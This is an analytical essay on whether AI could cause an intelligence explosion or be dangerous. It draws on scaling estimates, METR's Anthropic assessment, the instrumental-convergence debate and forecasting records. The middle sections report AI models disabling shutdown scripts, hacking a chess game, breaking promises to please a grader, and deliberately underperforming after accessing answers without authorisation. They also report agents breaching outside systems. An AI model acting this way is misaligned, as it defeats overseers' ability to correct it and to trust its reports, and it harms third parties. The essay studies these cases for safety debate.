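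Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Computers have become exponentially faster, while programs that play chess or forecast the weather have improved at a roughly steady rate. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar claim in *Three Observations* (2025), the essay that Brock takes as the plainest statement that intelligence comes in amounts. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. The scaling laws also support Thorstad's objection. By Hoffmann's formula, more than a quarter of a model's reducible prediction error would remain even after a 4,096-fold gain in efficiency.

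But whether progress counts as steady depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much against them, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether the rating or the odds is the right measure of a program's intelligence, so Thorstad's objection is open to Pinker's objection that intelligence has no natural unit.

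The growth model avoids the problem by measuring research instead of intelligence. Its answer depends on whether software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much useful research. Thorstad is right that defenders of an intelligence explosion must show that it can, and that Good and Chalmers did not. If he means that the evidence favours a slowdown, he overstates his case, because the little evidence available is mixed.

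### Would chips and experiments hold it back?

To discover a better training method, an AI company has to test ideas by training models, which ties up chips for days or months. If AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments. Pinker's point about evidence therefore also applies to AI research, the science that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

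Whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how well researchers can make up for it. Clever researchers might learn more from each experiment, design smaller experiments or stop bad ones sooner. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies divided their spending between staff and computing power as the relative price of the two changed. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift towards whichever becomes cheaper.

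Two models of the same companies led to opposite conclusions about whether a limited supply of chips would stop an intelligence explosion. The basic model implied that researchers and computing power could readily replace each other, so extra AI researchers could drive an explosion even with a fixed supply of chips. The second model allowed for the fact that experiments near the frontier need more computing power as the best AI models grow. It suggested that adding researchers or chips would achieve little without more of the other, so a shortage of chips would stop the explosion early.

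The second model seems closer to how AI laboratories work, since a method that helps a small model can fail on a large one. But four companies over eleven years are a small sample, and none of them ever had a million researchers and a strong reason to economise on chips. It is also hard to know how much a much better researcher would learn with the same equipment, since even two physicists can learn very different amounts from the same laboratory.

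### What Forethought estimates

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate *r* for AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly researchers had reduced the computing power needed for a given result, for instance in recognising images, with how quickly cumulative research effort had grown. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled four times, *r* would be 1.5.

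Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden published *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They used a central estimate for *r* of 1.2 but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. In the simple model above, progress slows at *r* = 0.4, with each doubling taking about 1.5 times as long as the one before. At *r* = 3.6 progress speeds up, with each doubling taking a sixth as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, an infinite number of doublings would be complete in about seven months.

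Davidson and Houlden's model is more realistic than the simple one because they let *r* fall as software approaches its limits. They concluded that full automation of AI research would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They gave only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. So even the researchers who take the explosion most seriously mostly expect a burst of rapid progress that slows down, rather than the simple model's infinite growth. Three years of progress is still a great deal. It is the gap between GPT-4, the best public model at the end of 2023, and the best public model at the end of 2026.

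In historical estimates of *r*, some of the progress attributed to research effort came from bigger experiments, because AI researchers had rapidly growing supplies of chips throughout the period. With a fixed supply of chips, the true *r* would be lower. The estimates also err in the other direction, because better software gives a company cleverer researchers as well as more of them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. A modest correction could take an *r* of 1.2 below the threshold of 1.

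### What METR found at Anthropic

Until 2026, estimates like these rested on the assumption that AI would eventually do AI research. Researchers can now look for the effect directly, and the best outside attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

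METR compared progress in the year since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the capability index that combines many tests.

| Finding | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
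| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80%, very uncertain |

The third row is the most awkward for the headline result. METR offered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models less closely to standard tests than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would mean that some of the acceleration isn't real.

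*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, although causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making its research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

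Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see. METR also warned that much of the removed material could be interpreted in several ways.

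Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. He highlights that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop AI research from accelerating further. That counts against sceptics who expected chips or experiments to be holding research back by now.

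METR compared the average pace in two periods, and a doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1. When AI first takes over a large share of research, the pace of progress jumps whatever the value of *r*. It then falls as ideas get harder to find if *r* is 0.7, but keeps rising if *r* is 1.2. A second assessment using the same methods could begin to distinguish these cases by measuring whether the next equal gain took more or less time.

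People also still have to do some of the work. In the METR trials that Newsroom America described, for example, models failed to design useful tests of AI. In the growth model, any job that only people can do becomes the slow step, as the experiments did for Aaronson's Einstein. If those jobs take up 20% of the original time, AI can never make the whole process more than five times as fast.

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for automated research, but the company and its evaluator, METR, disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had passed the threshold by then. This disagreement suggests that an intelligence explosion might be well under way before anyone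 agreed that it had started.

### How fast could the world absorb it?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring change slowly because a technology has to pass through several stages, each at its own pace. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A new model can take months to develop, whereas a hospital or a court may need years to decide what to trust it with.

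Their main historical example is electric power. Factory owners in the late nineteenth century gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own small motor, rearranged the factory floor around the work and retrained their staff. The technology already existed, and a better motor would not have removed the need for these changes.

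They expect even more delay where mistakes can kill people. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. After a failure like that, doctors want trials before they rely on the next program. Driverless cars have a similar problem, because companies need experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but the cars won't be allowed on many roads until they are safer.

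Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for most of the economy, and it counts heavily against Kurzweil's picture of a whole civilisation transformed within a few years. A machine might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but the trial would still have to follow patients for years. The argument is much weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build the models are also the first to use them, can change their working methods in a week, and rarely need a regulator to approve new research code. If AI has really doubled the pace at Anthropic within a year, then the part of the economy that matters most for an intelligence explosion has adopted AI much faster than industry adopted electricity.

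Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI can't learn everything inside a laboratory. Skill at running a business or treating patients comes partly from trying things in the world and seeing what happens, so AI that improved only through its own research might stay poor at much else. This is their strongest point against the intelligence explosion itself, and Chalmers's argument leaves open the same doubt about whether skill at building AI would bring other skills with it. The general factor in language models suggests that a good deal would carry over, though the models' weakness at open-ended work suggests that some would not.

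Slow adoption also protects less against harm than against disruption, because people who want to misuse AI don't wait for an institution to approve it. A hospital may spend three years deciding whether to let an AI read its scans, but in that time someone could use AI to attack its computers over the internet.

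## Would a machine without human drives be dangerous?

It could be. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it could resist shutdown without having ambition or a fear of death. This refutes the sceptics' argument that only evolved creatures would seek power, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. The machine would also have to plan far ahead, pursue something that people didn't intend and be able to do so without people stopping it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training can produce unintended goals, but not that a model would pursue such a goal for long, or could kill everyone if it did.

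### The argument from evolution

Steven Pinker argues that intelligence helps us reach our goals but doesn't supply them. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and hoard resources. A machine designed by engineers doesn't have that evolutionary history. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) finds it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve any problem but with no wish to dominate anyone.

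His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* repeats the argument with funnier examples. In an extract published by Popular Science, *We’re told to fear robots*, he points out that jets fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle. He adds that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

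Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. Among Asian elephants, the males are the ones that fight. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone has more to do with the drive to dominate than intelligence does. LeCun later predicted, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, that people would stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves because the machines would get their goals from people.

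One reply is that natural selection applies to AI too. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* attributes this view to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish systems. Human Progress answers that people domesticate AI, shaping it to be cooperative and safe. Domestication better describes what developers are trying to do. But developers, like breeders, can select only for behaviour they see, so a system that misbehaves only when unobserved would pass.

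The other reply accepts what Pinker and LeCun say about evolution. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a response to LeCun on LessWrong, points out that even animals usually seek dominance to get something else, such as food or mates. A machine might also seek dominance as a means to some other goal.

### Intelligence doesn't choose the goal

Bostrom's first premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. So a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the decimals of pi.

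Pinker and Bostrom start from nearly the same premise, that intelligence doesn't determine goals. It follows, as Pinker concludes, that a highly intelligent machine need not want to rule us. It also follows, as Bostrom concludes, that such a machine need not care about us.

Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that such goals are worthless, or that harming people for them is wrong. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be a superb planner without ever grasping moral truths, even if there are some that move anyone who fully grasps them. The reply works, but the thesis establishes only that a dangerous combination of goals and intelligence is possible, and does not show how likely engineers are to produce one.

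Pinker's second argument is against stories in which an AI takes an instruction too literally. For example, an AI floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on dopamine drips because it was told to make people happy. He says that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because the AI in them is intelligent enough to rewire brains but can't understand a request.

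Pinker's second argument, that a smart machine would understand what we meant, has held up well as a description of language models. They rarely mistake a figure of speech for an order, and the literal-minded genie is a poor guide to how they fail. But if being smart is not the same as wanting something, as Pinker's first argument holds, then a machine could know what we want without wanting it too, just as a burglar can understand the law against burglary and still break it. His second argument therefore works only if developers have already made the machine care about what we meant.

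### An agent with a long computation to finish

Bostrom's other premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, getting better technology and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued this in a 2008 talk, using the example of a chess-playing robot (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself to other machines and try to steal resources, because it cannot play chess when it is switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the logic, though some of his adult audiences became furious.

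LeCun objects that such subgoals are much weaker than drives built into an agent. Bostrom, on the other side, points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a computation that takes 100 days. It feels nothing and places no value on its own survival. Each day there is a 1% chance that technicians will shut it down for good because they need the computer. If the agent does nothing to stop them, its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

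Suppose the machine could disable the shutdown command, with a 20% chance that the technicians notice and pull the plug at once. Disabling the command would raise its chance of finishing the computation to 80%. An agent that picks the plan most likely to finish the computation will therefore disable the command.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, however. In the table, a finished computation is worth 1 and an unfinished one is worth 0.

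| Version of the example | Leave the command alone | Disable it | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.80 | Disable |
| The task takes ten minutes | 0.9999 | 0.80 | Leave |
| The technicians notice 70% of the time | 0.37 | 0.30 | Leave |
| The agent loses 0.5 for interfering | 0.37 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | Leave |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument more starkly in a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His robot fetches coffee and has a button that switches off a person who might switch the robot off. The robot will press the button however small the chance of interruption, which Russell called "a simple mathematical observation". He is right, but only because pressing the button has no downside for the robot. In most real situations, interfering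 with people carries some risk, and the robot has to weigh that against the risk of being switched off.

### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes an agent that can think about the technicians. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a critique from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program never could, because it searches only through chess moves, which don't include unplugging, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. This is true of an ordinary chess program, however much computing power it has.

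A language model that can run commands on a computer can try to win at chess in ways that a chess program can't. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told several models to win against a powerful chess engine. Some of the models trained to reason at length often hacked the game instead of playing it, for instance by editing the file that recorded where the pieces stood. They did this to win, as instructed, and not to protect themselves.

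Another assumption is that the goal takes a long time or never ends. LeCun pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, so you can turn it off. Bostrom had considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on checking for ever and gathering resources for more checks. But he adds that this happens only if the agent loses nothing it values by checking. A deadline, or a rule that 99% certainty is enough, should stop the checking. Limited goals therefore seem much safer, but customers also want agents to run a business or a research programme, which has no natural end.

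The example also assumes a machine that does not accept correction. LeCun thinks people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compares it to building a car without brakes. He would also make the goal easy to change when problems appear. Pinker similarly argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that society's laws, norms and institutions have a long record of directing technology toward human purposes.

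The last row of the table shows that a penalty can work, but it has to cover everything the agent might try. If it covers only the shutdown command, the agent could copy itself to another computer or persuade the technicians to give it another week. Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about what people want. An attempt to shut it down would then be evidence that people no longer want the computation, so finishing it would be worth little.

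Zador's main objection was that the robot would probably get caught. Attacking people invites retaliation, and people could build other robots to protect themselves. This objection (the third row of the table) is a good reason not to expect an AI to rebel if it is weaker than the people and machines watching it. Bostrom concedes that agents with rivals of similar power may not find it worthwhile to grab resources. But this protection weakens as AI improves, because a more capable agent is harder to catch.

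LeCun cited Facebook, his employer at the time, as evidence that people correct bad objectives, since it had stopped maximising clicks once the harm became clear. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to humanity's existence. If so, they disagreed partly about how much risk is tolerable.

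### Do developers get the goals they train for?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't even give an AI the goal they intend. Developers train a system until it behaves well, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, and who later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence would end up with goals at least slightly different from ours, pursue them relentlessly and eliminate us when we got in the way.

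A 2022 experiment illustrates the first part of the argument. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end. It had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, and nobody could have discovered this by watching it during training.

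The libertarian magazine Reason published a hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, which makes any very intelligent machine dangerous by definition. It argues that a system can predict without steering, as Google Maps predicts your journey but can't drive your car. It says that language models only predict, and that the parts that turn them into agents are conventional software that engineers write and understand.

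The complaint about the definition is fair, but it doesn't make AI any safer, because companies are deliberately building systems that steer. The claim about software is mostly wrong. In a typical agent, the language model chooses the commands that the conventional program runs, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve the model's choices.

Reason argues more convincingly that people have always relied on things they didn't fully understand, including crops and markets. It adds that a superintelligence would face markets and societies that nobody can predict accurately, however clever they are. This counts against the idea of an all-powerful machine, but it is less reassuring about control. Farmers could learn from thousands of years of failed harvests because someone always survived to plant the next crop, but people might not survive a failure to control a superintelligence.

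The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the comparison with evolution in an online review. AI developers can try to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, whereas no one designed humans to keep maximising their descendants in a world of supermarkets and contraceptives. Developers can test a system in thousands of artificial settings, look inside it and train it again. These methods make the outcome in the book less likely than the comparison suggests, though they don't help with a system that behaves well because it recognises the tests.

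Yudkowsky and Soares argue convincingly that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that an AI has the intended goal, but much less convincingly that any difference would be fatal. An agent with slightly wrong goals might want something limited, or might do better by cooperating with people than by risking a fight. In the worked example, changing one number was enough to make the agent leave the technicians alone.

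### Models that work for the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader (usually a program that scores its work) rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same way in either case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described a way to tell the two apart. They tried it on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

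The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, and was given a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

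| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

What the grader was expected to reward had a small effect on the early version's choices and mostly determined the late version's. The same thing happened with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the change had to do with graders in particular.

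One record of the late model's reasoning bears directly on Pinker's second argument, because the model broke a promise without having misunderstood anybody. It recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but the percentages show that it was not an isolated case.

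The study has clear limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. It covers a single training run and mostly short tasks, and these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to plant the conflict between the grader and the leadership. However, they cite a case that nobody set up, in which, according to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

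This is strong evidence for the fourth step of the argument for catastrophe, that AI may pursue goals we did not intend, but weak evidence about extinction. A model that pursues a high score on a programming task doesn't need to plan beyond the end of the task or take over the world. Testing is the more immediate worry. If a model behaves well because it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour, it will pass its safety tests, and its developers will learn little about what it does when no grader is present.

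### Shutdown and break-ins

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research have tested a case very close to the worked example. They gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown, and in one set-up this happened 97% of the time. But the rate changed a great deal with the wording and placement of the instructions, which suggests that the models had no settled aim of staying on. They may just have learned in training to finish the task whatever gets in the way, which would be enough for instrumental convergence.

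Companies have also reported that their agents broke into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the agent behind a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had got into four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). In September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had accessed some U.S. government website data (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*). That month, Google confirmed three breaches of outside companies by a model it was testing (Gibson, 2026, *Google agents attack outside companies*).

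These incidents show that agents can do damage outside the laboratory without a human choosing the target, but they don't show what the agents were trying to achieve. Google had told its model to attack a fictional company, so the aim of attacking came from people, and the model's failure was that it attacked real companies. An agent might also break into a system to cut corners on an ordinary task, or to gather resources for a goal of its own. Only the last would be the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and we can't tell from a list of breached systems which explanation is correct.

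To get from a break-in to extinction, an agent would have to keep the same unintended goal for months, hide it from people who were looking for it, and gain enough control over weapons, laboratories or infrastructure to survive their response. Pinker expected in 2015 that there would be "plenty of time for feedback" as AI improved, and these incidents are the kind of feedback he had in mind. Google's breaches happened in May, and the company confirmed them four months later.

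## Whose predictions about AI have held up?

Since about 2019, people who expected rapid progress have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than sceptics have. For several decades before that, the sceptics were more accurate. Both camps have been worse at predicting AI's effects on society, and a forecast of extinction is partly a prediction about those effects.

### Simon and Dreyfus

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A computer didn't beat a world champion in a match until 1997, and machines still can't do every human job.

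Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that intelligence needs a body, attacked such forecasts in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He noticed that AI projects tended to succeed quickly at first and then stall, and for a generation he was right about the pace of progress. He was wrong about chess. He argued that a program that searched through possible moves could not rival a master, who sees at once which part of the board matters. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of his day, but he had doubted the method that Deep Blue used to win.

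### What larger models would still get wrong

Sceptics of language models have done worst when predicting that more text and computing power would not solve a particular problem. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were correctly answering questions about such situations by the following year.

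Gary Marcus showed in 2020 that GPT-2 couldn't complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. This was a test of an existing model, not a forecast. When the example came up in the 2022 debate on Scott Aaronson's blog, Alexander predicted that larger models would get such sums right, and by Alexander's account Steven Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do them in 2023.

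Alexander also criticises Pinker for a February 2023 interview in the Harvard Gazette. Pinker pointed out that ChatGPT couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander treats this as a repeat of the same failed prediction, which is a little unfair, because a person can doubt that AI will improve exponentially and still expect it to improve a good deal. Even so, Pinker's doubt has held up badly, because the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially.

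Marcus did better when he predicted unreliability in general. In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, he wrote that it would still make stupid errors, present falsehoods as facts and fall short of AGI. He was right about all three, but this sort of prediction is much harder to get wrong, because any model that ever makes mistakes will provide examples.

To his credit, Marcus has also been willing to bet on his forecasts. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. AI now looks close to doing one of them, turning proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check, but not another, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will manage eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

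Alexander's best-known bet shows how hard it is to settle even a narrow question. In June 2022 image generators often muddled the parts of a scene, and a reader called Vitor doubted that they would soon improve. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got at least three of the five scenes right, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, using a Google model that wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Vitor disagreed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. GPT-4o drew all five scenes in 2025, before the deadline. Alexander was right that image generators would improve, but he had misjudged the 2022 images when he first claimed victory.

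### Daniel Kokotajlo's first scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined and then left OpenAI, wrote the year-by-year story *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed the date could mistake the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) assesses 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, judging 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The marking took about an hour, and the marker changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Even a harsher marker would probably have been impressed. Kokotajlo had predicted that by 2025 developers would favour letting models run longer before answering over making them bigger, which is roughly the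 trend OpenAI's o1 started. He also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, and people to argue about the confusing results.

Kokotajlo also got some predictions wrong, and he discussed them with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used programming, mathematics and web research. Above all, he expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, which didn't happen. He told Collier that he had basically missed this one, although he is unsure how much covert propaganda there is.

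The 2025 evaluation likewise found that his technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society. His predictions were sometimes too cautious rather than too dramatic. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, and the real number is over a billion.

### "AI 2027" against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) continued the story with a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and improves itself into a superintelligence by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, graded its own predictions for 2025 the following February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

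| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score was already 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Across all its measures, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the scenario's dramatic year would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Other ways of averaging gave 75% or 84%. One important measure, the growth of time horizons, was either 66% or 104%, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

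By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the speed at 70% to 90%. It also lists failed predictions that this figure doesn't measure. China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, and the leading American companies had not secured themselves against the kinds of attacker that the scenario predicted they would. The biggest miss was the prediction that the public would care more about AI, since the survey chosen to track this showed no increase.

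This way of grading somewhat favours the scenario. It assumes that the world is following the story and measures only how fast, though the later chapters might never happen. But the authors published numbers that could be proved wrong, which few people on either side have done, and progress has been only modestly slower than those numbers predicted.

### Did they keep moving the date?

Critics accuse Kokotajlo and his colleagues of pushing back their predictions of doom whenever they fail to come true. In January 2026 several newspapers ran stories such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies that much of the coverage confused the most likely year with the median, the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening.

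A forecaster's most likely year for AGI and their median year can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the eight years after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were already later. They are partly to blame for the confusion, because they put the year in the title and didn't add a prominent explanation until November 2025.

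The medians did move, however. These are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

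Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers in 2027. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

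The best-known forecasters of fast progress have recently been surprised by its speed, which should embarrass people who assumed that they always exaggerate. But within two years, their predicted dates moved about three years later and then earlier again. The latest change was largely due to one report with wide margins of error, so there is no good reason to treat 2027 as more settled now than it was in 2025.

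### Alarms and hype that failed

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. There is little sign that GPT-2 would have done much harm even without the warning, though in principle the warning could have given people time to prepare.

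More recently, *2025 in AI predictions* lists as likely false a forecast that an AI incident would kill hundreds of people or do billions of dollars of damage in 2025. It also includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of that year. The best score was 37.2%.

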